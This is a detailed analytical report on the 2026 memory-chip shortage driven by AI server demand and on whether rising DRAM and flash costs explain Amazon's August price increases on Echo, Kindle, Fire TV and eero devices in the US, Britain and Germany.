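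Britain has no fixed 30-day rule, but the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits misleading claims about prices, including claimed savings. The Chartered Trading Standards Institute has advised shops to consider how long they charged the higher price compared with the sale price. It has also advised them not to use a recommended price that is not genuine or is well above what shops generally charge. Whether a claimed saving on the Fire TV sticks is misleading would therefore depend largely on how long British shops charged the new prices after the back-to-school sale ended on 3 September.

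## Memory price surveys: what rose, why, and for how long

Without cost figures from Amazon, the closest substitute is market research firms' estimates of what large buyers pay for memory. TrendForce, in Taiwan, and Counterpoint Research have both followed the shortage closely. TrendForce estimates that consumer DRAM cost more than two and a half times as much in spring 2026 as at the end of 2025.

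### How the firms collect prices

TrendForce's DRAMeXchange division asks memory makers what they charge and device makers what they pay, then estimates a price range for each product. It publishes only the high, low and average prices, according to DRAMeXchange's *Price Information Center*. It updates consumer DRAM prices monthly, and prices for eMMC and the low-power DRAM in phones quarterly.

The published contract prices exclude special deals between memory makers and a small group of strategic customers, according to DRAMeXchange's *FAQ*. Amazon could easily be one of them, since it buys memory for data centres as well as speakers. The surveys therefore describe the market Amazon buys in, but Amazon may have paid more or less than the average.

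Spot prices cover only about 5% to 10% of DRAM output, and DRAMeXchange notes that they normally run above contract prices when chips are scarce. In late November 2026 a 1GB DDR4 chip had an average spot price of $43.32, according to the Ukrainian site GSMinfo's *Ціни на пам’ять DDR4 нарешті почали знижуватися після рекордного подорожчання*. Amazon is very unlikely to pay close to that, since it was selling an Echo Dot for $40 at about that time.

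Counterpoint runs a monthly tracker of memory for phones, PCs, servers, cars and consumer devices. The firm interprets contract and spot prices and forecasts a few quarters ahead, according to Counterpoint Research's *Counterpoint Memory Solutions Series* (2026). Its figures are harder to judge than TrendForce's because that description does not identify whom the firm surveys.

### Forecasts and outcomes

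Many of the percentages in news reports are forecasts that TrendForce makes around the start of a quarter, while buyers and sellers are still negotiating. During this shortage, these forecasts have tended to be too low. For the last quarter of 2025, TrendForce first forecast that prices of conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) would rise 8–13%. It then raised the forecast to 18–23%, as the electronics trade site Evertiq reported in *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). The actual increase was 45–50%, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026).

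TrendForce also raised its forecast for the next quarter's price increase, from 55–60% to 90–95%, in *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). The final figure was 93–98%, according to its *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026).

The table below gives TrendForce's latest figure for each quarter. Each percentage is the change from the previous quarter, and "F" marks a forecast that no final figure has replaced.

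| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | Consumer DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 45–50% | – | – |
| Q1 2026 | 93–98% | 75–80% | 85–90% (F) |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% (F) | 45–50% (F) | 70–75% (F) |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% (F) | above 13–18% (F) | 10–15% (F) |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% (F) | slower rise, no figure (F) | 15–20% (F) |

The two consumer DRAM percentages come from Evertiq's *Limited capacity and order shifts push consumer DRAM prices higher*. The first-quarter flash figure is a March forecast reported in SemiMedia's *TrendForce sees NAND flash revenue jump on AI demand* (2026). The conventional DRAM and flash forecasts come from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) for the second quarter, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) for the third, and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4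 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) for the fourth.

Successive increases multiply. Take a consumer DRAM chip that cost $2.00 in the last quarter of 2025:

- After a rise of 75–80%, it costs $3.50 to $3.60.
- After a further 45–50%, it costs $5.08 to $5.40.

The price is then 2.5 to 2.7 times what it was two quarters earlier, an increase of 154–170%. Adding the percentages together would understate it as 120–130%.

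Other estimates for the second quarter are higher than TrendForce's general forecast. In *Memory Price Tracker July 2026*, Counterpoint's research director MS Hwang reported that the price of DRAM for phones had nearly doubled in a quarter. SigmaIntel estimated that consumer memory prices rose by up to 89%, and by 48% for an ordinary 2GB chip, according to Wccftech's *Memory Shortages Have Destroyed The Consumer Segment As DRAM Prices Surge*. Electronics Media's *[Insights] Memory Spot Price Update* reported that flash contract prices also settled higher than TrendForce had expected.

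Memory makers' revenue equals price times volume, so it provides a partial check on the price forecast. DRAM revenue grew by 59.5% in the second quarter on only slightly larger shipments, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*. That fits the forecast price increase of 58–63% well.

TrendForce's third-quarter forecast for DRAM prices looks too low. It had estimated that prices, including HBM, would rise by 8–13% and that shipments would grow only modestly. DRAM revenue grew by 24.5%, according to the Taiwanese news site udn's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. If prices rose as forecast, shipments would have had to grow by 10–15% to produce that increase.

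The accounts of Nanya, a Taiwanese company that makes mostly older types of DRAM, are more informative about cheap devices. Its revenue rose by almost 60% in the third quarter, which udn links to much higher selling prices. Over the year, revenue rose from $627 million to nearly $4.2 billion, 6.7 times as much. Some of that increase came from selling more chips, but a small company with full factories cannot raise its output nearly that much in a year.

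### How demand from AI reached cheap chips

The memory shortage began when cloud providers bought more servers. An AI server needs a lot of ordinary server DRAM as well as HBM. As AI companies moved from training models to running them for customers, data centres also bought more general-purpose servers. TrendForce reported that their orders spread from HBM and the largest memory modules to server modules of many sizes. The firm put 2026 server shipment growth at 17% in *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026).

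Memory makers had a reason to favour those customers. Evertiq reported that in mid-2025 the current generation of HBM carried a price premium of more than four times over DDR5. HBM takes far more wafers to make than the same amount of ordinary DRAM, so shifting production to it reduces total memory output.

Ordinary DRAM became so expensive that its profit margins passed those of HBM, usually considered the most profitable memory, in the last quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint figures in GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026*. TechInsights found in *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* that the two were selling at nearly the same price, although HBM cost about three times as much to make. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* of May 2026 called the reversal temporary and expected HBM prices to catch up. Until then, manufacturers had the most incentive to make ordinary server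 DRAM. This made no difference to buyers of small DDR4 chips, who were competing with servers in either case.

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron put server products first and cut wafers for DDR4 and older generations. They could switch quickly because the chips share production lines, as Jishnu and Ansari (2026) note in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*. Major suppliers had already announced in 2025 that they would stop making some of the older chips. China's CXMT, which might have filled the gap, was also moving to DDR5 for servers, according to Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Tracker January 2026* (2026).

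Buyers of older types of memory chip turned to Taiwan, where Nanya, Winbond and PSMC still make them. According to Evertiq, the three had a combined 2.5% of DRAM revenue at the end of 2025, against 90.5% for Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. If those larger companies gave up products worth 2.5% of the market, the Taiwanese companies would have to double in size to replace that supply. They are building new factories, and PSMC has licensed technology from Micron, but TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* of 8 July 2026 concluded that the extra output could not fill the gap soon.

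AI also increased demand for the old chips themselves. Server solid-state drives and data-centre networking equipment both contain some DRAM, and TrendForce expected them to be the main source of growth in demand for consumer DRAM in the second half of 2026, mostly for 1GB and 2GB chips. Amazon may therefore be competing with data centres for the chips in a Fire TV stick with 2GB of working memory, as well as for factory capacity.

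AI demand is the main cause in every survey, but none estimates how much prices would have risen without it. The shortage also worsened because PC makers built up large stocks in the first half of the year and the leading memory manufacturers made what TrendForce calls "disciplined production cuts". Jason Chen, head of the computer maker Acer, has accused memory makers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. Chen has an interest in making this claim because Acer buys a lot of memory.

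### Why the oldest and smallest chips rose so fast

In March 2026, the average price of a 4-gigabit DDR4 chip rose by more than 20%, according to TrendForce's *Limited Capacity and Order Shifts Drive March Consumer DRAM Price Surge* (2026). A basic Kindle has that much working memory. Prices of larger chips rose much less, while prices of DDR3 and DDR2, which are even older, rose by 20–40%. A price rising 20% a month would increase by 73% in a quarter.

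Device makers spread the shortage to older generations of memory as they looked for more reliable supplies. Some redesigned DDR4 products to use DDR3, and some redesigned DDR3 products to use DDR2, which created shortages of those chips too, according to TrendForce's *Consumer DRAM Shortages Extend to DDR2 Products* (2026). TrendForce estimated that DDR2 prices would rise by 55–60% in the second quarter and 35–40% in the third. Meanwhile, Winbond, one of the main suppliers of DDR2, was leaving DDR2 for more profitable chips.

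Consumer electronics companies also tend to order less memory than cloud providers and have less bargaining power. TrendForce gave that as a reason for forecasting a 40–45% rise in consumer DDR4 prices in the third quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Transition Between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends*. It forecast a 10–15% rise for conventional DRAM as a whole.

That early start helps to explain why the table shows consumer DRAM rising by less than conventional DRAM in the first half of 2026, even though prices for the oldest chips were jumping every month. Korean suppliers were already charging high prices for consumer DRAM, and some buyers could not afford to pay more. By the end of March, the memory in some low-margin products cost more than the product sold for, according to TrendForce.

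Counterpoint's *600% Memory Price Surge Threatens Telcos’ Broadband Router, Set-Top Box Supply* (2026) covers a longer period, which includes the 2025 rise. Counterpoint found that memory prices for routers and similar products rose almost sevenfold in nine months, compared with threefold for smartphone memory. Router makers without secure supplies or much negotiating power suffered most. Amazon makes eero routers, but it is a far larger customer than most router companies and probably got better terms.

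By November, the oldest types of memory were so scarce that a 2GB DDR4 chip cost $78.25 on the spot market, while a DDR5 chip of the same size cost $60.83, according to GSMinfo. DDR5 is faster, so buyers would not normally pay more for DDR4. But a device whose processor only works with DDR4 would need a redesign to use DDR5, so its maker has little choice but to pay the higher price.

Amazon does not disclose which generation each device uses, and some devices may contain low-power DRAM instead. TrendForce forecast that the price of one low-power type, LPDDR4X, would rise by about 90% in the first quarter. Its *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) reports a further increase of at least 70–75% in the second. Both increases are larger than those for consumer DRAM. If Kindles use LPDDR4X, the consumer DRAM column understates how much the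 price of their working memory rose.

### Storage chips

Flash became scarce for similar reasons. Cloud providers wanted solid-state drives for their servers, and memory makers were investing in DRAM and HBM instead of new flash factories, according to TrendForce's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026). Early in the year, some memory makers had switched parts of their flash production lines to DRAM.

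In the second quarter, eMMC had the tightest supply of any flash product. TrendForce found that suppliers were giving priority to server drives, which use some of the same production capacity and earn them much more. Demand for eMMC had not fallen enough to compensate. Phone sales were weak, but expensive phones still needed UFS, a related type of fast storage, and orders from carmakers and industrial companies had recovered a little.

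The shortage of eMMC eased sooner than that of consumer DRAM. Most phone brands had finished buying parts for their 2026 models by mid-year, and TrendForce described eMMC as relatively more abundant in the third quarter. By the fourth quarter, makers of televisions and set-top boxes could not afford to pay more. udn's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* reports that negotiations were by then limited to confirming prices for small orders.

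TrendForce expected price increases to speed up in the fourth quarter for only one memory product, server drives. The storage in a Kindle or a Fire TV stick therefore probably went up by less than the 15–20% the table shows for all NAND flash.

### Why the increase came in August

Memory contract prices were already rising more slowly when Amazon raised its device prices. Seven weeks earlier, TrendForce had forecast that conventional DRAM contract prices would rise 13–18% in the third quarter, down from 58–63% in the second. Phone and PC makers had reached the limit of what they could afford. Several American cloud providers had also signed long-term agreements that restricted further increases, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026).

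By the end of July, PC makers and their memory suppliers were deadlocked over prices, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Jul. 2026* (2026). TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* of 5 August 2026 reported that the talks had carried over into August.

This weakens Amazon's explanation less than it seems to. Prices were still rising from a record level, and TrendForce expected consumer DRAM prices to rise faster than those of any other type of DRAM that quarter.

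Device costs rise later than chip prices because companies keep stocks of chips and finished products. A speaker bought in August may contain memory from a spring contract. TrendForce described this delay in laptops, as expensive parts gradually moved through the stock. At the end of September, it expected the process to continue into the fourth quarter and noted that phone makers had used up their cheap memory, according to udn.

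The time between buying memory and selling devices can delay a cost increase by months. If Amazon sells devices one quarter after buying their memory, and pays average consumer DRAM prices, devices sold in spring would contain memory bought at first-quarter prices. Those sold in August would contain memory bought at second-quarter prices, which were 45–50% higher. Amazon's cost per device would have been rising quickly in August, even though new contract prices were not. With a two-quarter delay, the increase would not affect devices on sale until autumn.

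Amazon does not publish how much memory it keeps in stock, so the true delay is unknown. A delay is consistent with Amazon's statement that it absorbed the costs for as long as it could. But a price increase at almost any point between spring and Christmas would be consistent with some delay, so the price series cannot explain why Amazon chose 21 August.

### What forecasters expect in 2027 and 2028

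TrendForce expects DRAM prices to keep rising for most of 2027, but at a slowing pace. At an event in Seoul on 18 November, it forecast increases of 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5% for the year's four quarters, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Prices would then be 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

That forecast depends on server demand staying ahead of supply. Memory makers are building factories, but TrendForce did not expect these to add much output until 2028. It estimated the 2026 shortfall at only 1–2%, but even a gap that small can raise prices a lot, because a company that cannot get memory cannot ship its product. In the same outlook, however, TrendForce expected new factories and weak consumer electronics sales to push flash prices down in the second half of 2027.

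Nine days after the Seoul event, TrendForce published two scenarios for DRAM that run into 2028, which udn's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* sets out in detail. In its base case, prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028. This assumes that:

- consumer electronics companies cannot afford further increases
- North American cloud providers take most of the server memory that Chinese ones have stopped ordering
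- power shortages and stricter US policy on data centres slow the growth in server shipments in 2028, just as the new factories increase supply.

In the pessimistic case, prices start to fall in the last quarter of 2027 and fall faster in 2028. The case is pessimistic for memory makers, but lower prices would help Amazon's device business. It assumes that server manufacturers cut their orders, companies throughout the supply chain start running down their stocks, the US tightens export controls, and "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI computing, invest less.

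Jeff Pu, an analyst at the investment firm GF Securities, expects the contract price of DRAM to peak at $16 per gigabyte in 2027 and halve to $8 in 2028, according to TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?*. The drop would be 25% if demand holds up and 75% if it collapses, which Pu calls a return to "pre-AI pricing". Pu has also lowered the 2027 forecast and now expects increases of 6% and 3% in the first two quarters and none after that.

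Even a halving of prices would not undo the increases of 2026. If TrendForce's figures for the year are right, conventional DRAM will cost about four times as much at the end of 2026 as it did a year earlier. If the price then rises by Pu's 9% in 2027 before halving, it will still be more than twice that of late 2025. Only the 75% drop would bring it roughly back to its late-2025 level, which was already high.

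Counterpoint has changed its view several times. In February it thought prices might peak in the first half of 2026, but they did not. In March, Hwang ruled out a price correction in the second half of the year as long as cloud providers kept buying, and expected no meaningful volume of new chips before the second half of 2027, according to PC Gamer's *'There is no scenario where memory prices correct in the second half'*. By November, Counterpoint predicted smaller increases until early 2027 and stable prices from about mid-2027, close to TrendForce's base case.

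Other analysts doubt that prices will return to their old level. Wilford of Omdia told Consumer Reports that the price rise was "a ramp, not a bump". He argues that memory makers have got used to data-centre prices and have little reason to go back to low-margin chips. TechInsights expects memory makers' profit margins to settle above those of past cycles, assuming demand from AI keeps accelerating. The makers themselves warn of shortages until 2029 or 2030, according to Tom's Hardware, but they benefit when customers believe this and sign long contracts.

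Past errors are a reason to treat all of these forecasts with caution. TrendForce's first estimate for the end of 2025, made only one quarter ahead, was off by a factor of about four.

The outlook for the old chips in cheap devices is different again, and the evidence conflicts. In late October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who expected the leading manufacturers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's expectation of clear growth in total output from 2026 to 2028, unless the sources meant only the supply left for customers outside data centres.

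A month later, the spot price of a 1GB DDR4 chip had fallen by about 7% in three weeks, and DDR3 was falling too. GSMinfo also reports that TrendForce expects much more consumer DRAM in 2027 than in 2026, but still less than in 2024. Contract prices may follow the spot market down, but the savings would be delayed, as the increases were. If contract prices for these chips began to fall in the last quarter of 2027, many Fire TV sticks on sale that Christmas would still contain memory bought before prices fell.

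## Component cost estimates: whether memory explains the size of the increases

A sevenfold rise in the price of a chip can add little to the cost of a device if the chip was a small part of that cost. Market prices and teardowns, in which engineers open a device and identify its components, give a rough estimate of the increase in Amazon's memory costs. By this estimate, memory can account for the US price increases on the eero routers and most of the Fire TV sticks. The list prices of the Echo Dot, the Kindle and the Fire TV Cube rose by more than their memory costs probably did.

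### What a sevenfold increase does to a router

In February 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) reported that router memory prices had risen nearly sevenfold in nine months. It estimated from teardowns that memory made up more than 20% of the bill of materials for low- to mid-range routers, up from about 3% a year earlier.

If the other parts cost the same as before, the total rises by:

increase in parts cost = old share of memory × (price multiple − 1)

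If memory makes up 3% of the cost of a device's parts and rises to seven times its earlier price, the total cost of parts rises by 0.03 × 6, or 18%. A router with $50 of parts, including $1.50 of memory, would now have $10.50 of memory and $59 of parts in total.

Memory would then be 18% of the parts cost, slightly less than the 20% Counterpoint found. For memory to reach 20%, its price would have to be eight times its original level, which would add 21% to the total parts cost. The two findings are compatible because the gap is small and they cover different periods.

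Amazon raised the price of its eero three-packs by 14%. That figure is not directly comparable to an 18% increase in parts cost, because the list price covers more than parts. If parts make up half the list price, an 18% increase in their cost justifies a 9% increase in price.

But memory kept getting more expensive after February. TrendForce forecast that consumer DRAM prices would rise another 45–50% in the second quarter, which would take them from seven times the original price to about ten times. Parts would then cost about 28% more, an increase equal to 14% of the list price. The exact match with Amazon's increase is a coincidence, because it depends on assuming that parts make up half the list price and that memory accounts for the same share of parts costs in eero routers as in the cheaper routers in Counterpoint's study. Still, memory alone could produce an increase of about 14%.

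The same formula gives memory's earlier share of the Echo Dot's parts cost. For parts cost to rise by 60% when memory costs seven times as much, memory must have been 10% of that cost beforehand (0.60 ÷ 6). That is over three times the share in a router, but possible for a small speaker with few other expensive parts.

Even a 60% increase in parts cost would not justify a 60% increase in price. If the Dot's parts cost $20, a 60% increase would add $12, but Amazon raised the price by $30.

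### The memory in five devices

Amazon's *Device Specifications*, a page for app developers, lists the 2024 Fire TV Stick HD with 1GB of DDR4 memory and 8GB of storage, and the Fire TV Stick 4K Max with 2GB of low-power DDR4 and 16GB of storage. Amazon replaced the HD stick in April 2026, but the new model has the same processor and the same amounts of memory and storage, according to Cord Busters' *Amazon Launches New Fire TV Stick HD, Artline Freely TV*.

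The Fire TV Cube, which dates from 2022, has 2GB of DRAM and 16GB of storage, according to a listing on Woot, a discount shop that Amazon owns. The 4K Max has the same amounts. The basic Kindle has half a gigabyte of DRAM and 16GB of storage.

The fifth-generation Echo Dot, the model whose price rose in August, also has half a gigabyte of DRAM. Its storage capacity is less certain. *Amazon Echo Dot Rev 3 with Clock Teardown* identifies a half-gigabyte flash chip in a third-generation model, while the electronics site EE World found an 8GB chip in the fourth generation. The estimate below allows for either size.

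### What the chips cost

TrendForce (2025) listed a 1GB DDR4 chip at $1.35 at the end of April 2025, early in the price rise. According to Wccftech, the research firm SigmaIntel put the average price of 2GB of DRAM at $19.20 in the first quarter of 2026 and $28.50 in the second. The price per gigabyte therefore rose more than tenfold in about a year, from $1.35 to $14.25.

Storage prices are harder to find. The closest available figure is for MLC flash, an older type that stores two bits in each cell. *eMMC shortage sends NAND prices soaring, with further gains ahead* (Han) attributes the jump in MLC prices to a shortage of low-capacity eMMC. Ersa Electronics, a component seller, expected an MLC chip to reach $12.90 in the second quarter after rising 280% in a year, which implies a price of about $3.40 a year earlier. Han reports that contract prices doubled in the first quarter and could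 double again. If the second doubling brought the chip to $12.90, it would have cost about $6.45 after the first.

Ersa does not give the capacity of its chip, so the estimate assumes it is the usual MLC benchmark, which holds 16GB. Ersa's figure is the weakest number in the calculation, and it comes from a company that sells chips. But TrendForce's *eMMC/UFS Contract Price 2Q26* (2026) also reports that many quotes doubled that spring.

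The low estimate for each device uses first-quarter prices, as if Amazon had bought the memory two quarters before selling the device. The high estimate uses second-quarter prices. Both rest on several assumptions:

- Amazon paid the market average, and low-power DRAM rose as much as ordinary DRAM.
- Cost is proportional to capacity. The exception is the half-gigabyte DRAM chip in the high estimate, which costs $11.60, its April 2025 price multiplied by the same factor as for the 2GB of DRAM.
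- The Echo Dot has 0.5GB of storage in the low estimate and 8GB in the high one.

For the 4K Max, the high estimate is $25.80 for DRAM ($28.50 minus $2.70) plus $9.50 for storage ($12.90 minus $3.40), or about $35.

| Device | DRAM | Storage | Estimated extra memory cost | Increase in US list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo Dot | 0.5GB | 0.5–8GB | $4–15 | $30 |
| Kindle | 0.5GB | 16GB | $7–20 | $40 |
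| Fire TV Stick HD | 1GB | 8GB | $10–18 | $5 |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Max | 2GB | 16GB | $20–35 | $25 |
| Fire TV Cube | 2GB | 16GB | $20–35 | $60 |

One of each device costs $160 more at list price, while the extra memory in all five comes to between $60 and $124.

Amazon's costs could fall outside these ranges. A long-term agreement might have kept them lower. Ersa also gives a higher DRAM price than SigmaIntel, $20 for a 1GB DDR4 chip in May, which would raise the top of the 4K Max's range to about $47.

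Spot prices give an upper limit for the added component cost. A 1GB DDR4 chip cost $42.08 on the spot market on 28 July, according to Mobius Materials' *DRAM Market Report* (2026), and the last price change TrendForce (2026) reported before Amazon's increase was a rise of only 0.67%. If the Echo Dot's DRAM cost half as much as that chip, it would have added about $20, and storage would have added up to $5 more. So even a buyer paying spot prices would probably have had less than $30 of extra cost to recover.

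### How much of the cost Amazon passed on

Pass-through is the change in a product's price divided by the change in its cost. If a device costs $20 more to make and its price rises by $10, pass-through is 50%. If the price rises by $20, pass-through is 100%, and the buyer pays the full extra cost.

Based on list prices, pass-through was between 71% and 128% for the 4K Max and at most about 50% for the HD stick. It was at least 170% for the Cube, and about 200% for the Echo Dot and the Kindle even using the high cost estimate.

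Pass-through can exceed 100% even when higher costs are the real reason for a price increase. Suppose a speaker costs $30 to make and sells for $50, so cost is 60% of the price. If the cost rises by $10, the maker has to charge about $67 to keep the same percentage margin. That is an increase of about $17, or 167% of the added cost. Shops that keep a percentage of the selling price have a similar effect, because the maker receives only part of any increase.

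Amazon also sells some devices at a discount, so the average increase buyers pay can be smaller than the list-price increase. If half of Echo Dots sell at the Black Friday price, the average buyer pays about $19 more than a year ago, and if nine in ten do, about $10 more. Both figures are much closer to the $4–15 of extra memory cost than the $30 list-price increase is. The Cube's Black Friday price did not change, so if half of Cubes sell at that price and half at full price, the average increase is $30, which is within the range of its memory cost.

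That argument is weaker for the Kindle. Its Black Friday price was up by the full $40, twice the high estimate of its extra memory cost, although its October sale price was up by only $18.

Amazon's explanation accounts more easily for the large percentage increases than for the large dollar increases. An extra $15 adds 30% to the price of a $50 Echo Dot but less than 4% to that of a $400 Echo Show 21. Phones show the same pattern. Counterpoint Research's *Global Memory Price Tracker and Forecast, August 2026* (2026) found that memory had raised the parts cost of low-end smartphones by 70% in a year.

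Phones also provide a rough check on the dollar amounts. In March, Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* (2026) forecast that the retail prices of low-end phones, which typically had 6GB of DRAM and 128GB of storage, would rise by about $30. Amazon also raised the price of the Echo Dot by $30, although the speaker has a twelfth of the DRAM and at most a sixteenth of the storage. Memory became more expensive after March, so the forecast was probably too low by August, but not by enough to account for such a large difference in memory.

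### The Fire TV sticks in three countries

In the US, the price increases on the Fire TV sticks closely follow the amount of memory. The 4K Plus has 2GB of DRAM and 8GB of storage, according to Target's product page. It has 1GB more DRAM than the HD stick and the same storage, and its price rose by $15 more than the HD stick's. The 4K Max has 8GB more storage than the 4K Plus, and its price rose by $5 more than the 4K Plus's. The estimated extra cost, as given above, is $8–13 for a gigabyte of DRAM and $2–5 for 8GB of storage.

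The 4K Select, which has 1GB of DRAM according to 9to5Google, also fits the pattern. Its price rose by $10, more than the HD stick's and less than those of the two sticks with 2GB. This pattern is the best evidence in the price records that Amazon considered memory when it set the size of the increases, but it covers only four products and does not hold abroad.

The next table shows the increases without value-added tax, converted at round rates of $1.30 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro.

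| Device | US | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire TV Stick HD | $5 | $22 | $19 |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Select | $10 | $16 | $14 |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Plus | $20 | $22 | $14 |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Max | $25 | $33 | $34 |
| Fire TV Cube | $60 | $65 | $68 |

Four of the five devices went up by broadly similar amounts in all three countries. The HD stick is the exception, and exchange rates cannot explain the difference, because the pound would have to be worth about 30 cents for the British increase to equal the American one.

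The HD stick already cost more in Europe than in the US, so Amazon was not bringing unusually low European prices into line. Before the increase, the stick cost about $43 without tax in both Britain and Germany, compared with $35 in the US. After it, the stick cost about $65 in Britain, $63 in Germany and $40 in the US, which widened the gap.

The US increase may be small partly because the old price was recent. Amazon set the US price of the current HD stick at $34.99 in April 2026, according to HotHardware, when memory was already expensive. If Amazon allowed for first-quarter chip prices then, it had only about $8 of further cost to recover in August. But Amazon also set the old British price in April, and it raised that price by £20.

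The US price increase for the HD stick is unusual because it was much smaller than the estimated memory cost, while the increase in Europe was slightly larger. Amazon may have wanted to keep one stick under $40 in its largest market, where a cheap device can bring in advertising and subscription income for years. That is a guess, but some local commercial reason must have been involved. The increase in India also suggests this, since the price of the 4K Plus rose by well under $10 there.

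### The Fire TV Cube and the Echo Studio

The Fire TV Cube has the same amount of memory as the 4K Max, but its US price rose by $60, compared with $25 for the 4K Max. The percentage increases were almost identical in all three countries. Amazon seems to have raised both prices by the same percentage and then rounded. Because the Cube already cost more than twice as much, this added much more to its price than memory costs require.

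The Echo Studio kept its $219.99 price, while Amazon raised the prices of the Echo Dot Max, Echo Show 8 and Echo Show 11 by $20 to $30. Nusca reported that all four came out in autumn 2025, so the age of the Studio's price doesn't explain the difference. Its high price can't be the whole reason either. An extra $15 in costs is easier to absorb on a $220 speaker, where it is only 7% of the price, than on a $50 one, but the Echo Show 11 also cost $219.99 and went up by $30.

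The Show 11 does have a screen, and devices with screens tend to need more memory. The Echo Show 15 has 3GB of DRAM and 16GB of storage. The same method as before puts the extra cost at $28–48, compared with a price increase of $50. If the Studio has much less memory than that, Amazon had less reason to raise its price, but the same is true of the Echo Dot.

### Tariffs

American import tariffs are another possible cause. In January 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that tariffs had started to "creep into some of the prices" in its shop (Munis, 2026, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy sings a different tune on tariffs*). He was talking about independent sellers passing on their costs, not about Amazon's own devices.

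A month later, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Jassy to ask how much of Amazon's price increases came from tariffs. In the letter, on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website, she contrasted the January remark with Jassy's statements in May and June 2025 that prices had not risen appreciably. She also cited a CNBC report that prices on Amazon rose by an average of 5.7% between January and September 2025. That average covers Amazon's whole store and is much smaller than the median 25% increase on the devices.

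The overseas increases are strong evidence against tariffs as the main cause. US tariffs do not apply to a Kindle that Amazon ships to Germany, but the median increase on the same thirteen devices was almost as large there as in the US. Amazon also raised the HD stick's price far more in Europe than in the US.

The timing of the increases also fits poorly with tariffs as the cause. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use an emergency powers law to impose tariffs. The president began pursuing new tariffs on other legal grounds, so importers' costs did not necessarily fall. But the August increases came six months after the ruling, and Amazon did not mention tariffs when it explained them. Tariffs may have reduced Amazon's profit on devices sold in the US before August, which would have left it less able to absorb the cost of memory.

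### Margins, new models and discounts

Amazon's hardware margins have historically been thin, according to International Business Times' *Amazon Hikes Prices on Echo, Fire TV and Kindle Lines*. A company that has absorbed rising costs for months may eventually raise prices by more than the latest cost increase to restore its margin.

That does not fully explain the increases for the Echo Dot or the Kindle, because the estimates above already include the full rise in memory prices since April 2025. Even with the high estimate, a $15 increase would have restored the Dot's dollar margin to its level that spring. The other $15 must have another reason, such as recovering earlier losses, maintaining a percentage margin, preparing for further cost increases or making more profit per device.

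Amazon had reason to expect memory costs to rise further. If DRAM prices rose in the second half of 2026 as TrendForce forecast, the 2GB in a 4K Max would cost another $7–10 by the end of the year, and the half-gigabyte in an Echo Dot another $2–4. Expected increases therefore explain little of the gap for the Echo Dot, where it is widest.

Herrera noted at the time of the August increases that Amazon was also preparing an autumn event for its latest devices. The new Kindles came out in October at the August prices, so they seemed to cost the same as the old ones. If Amazon had kept the old prices until then, the basic model's $40 increase would have been part of the launch news.

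This explains the timing of the increases better than their size, and it does not fit every product. Amazon did not raise the prices of its Fire tablets before replacing them with much more expensive ones. The new Echo Dot cost $20 more than the old one did even after its price increase.

Finally, a higher list price allows larger advertised discounts. In 2025, a writer at The Shortcut predicted that technology companies would use higher list prices to offer deep discounts in the holiday sales. The Cube fits that prediction best because its Black Friday price is unchanged, while the basic Kindle fits it worst because its discount is unchanged.

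None of these explanations rules out memory, and Amazon probably had more than one reason. Memory is the only explanation that involves a large, measurable cost in every country. Margins and discounts are the most likely reasons for the part of the Dot and Cube increases that memory does not explain, but the evidence for them is indirect because Amazon does not publish its profit on each device.

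### Whether prices will fall when memory does

Economists have often found that prices respond faster to a rise in costs than to a fall. In *Prices Rise Faster than They Fall*, Peltzman (2000) studied 77 consumer and 165 producer goods and found this pattern in more than two thirds of the markets. On average, the immediate response to a cost increase was at least twice the response to a decrease, and the difference lasted at least five to eight months.

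One possible explanation is that shoppers compare prices less carefully when prices are falling, which reduces the pressure on sellers to cut them. Another is that companies wait to see whether a lower cost will last before cutting prices. Warren's letter raises a similar concern about tariffs, that companies could receive refunds while shoppers kept paying the higher prices.

Two of Peltzman's other findings make the asymmetry less certain for Amazon. It was weaker for goods whose input costs were more volatile, and memory prices are very volatile. It also did not appear in the pricing of a single large supermarket chain, which Amazon resembles more than it does a market where costs pass through many separate wholesalers.

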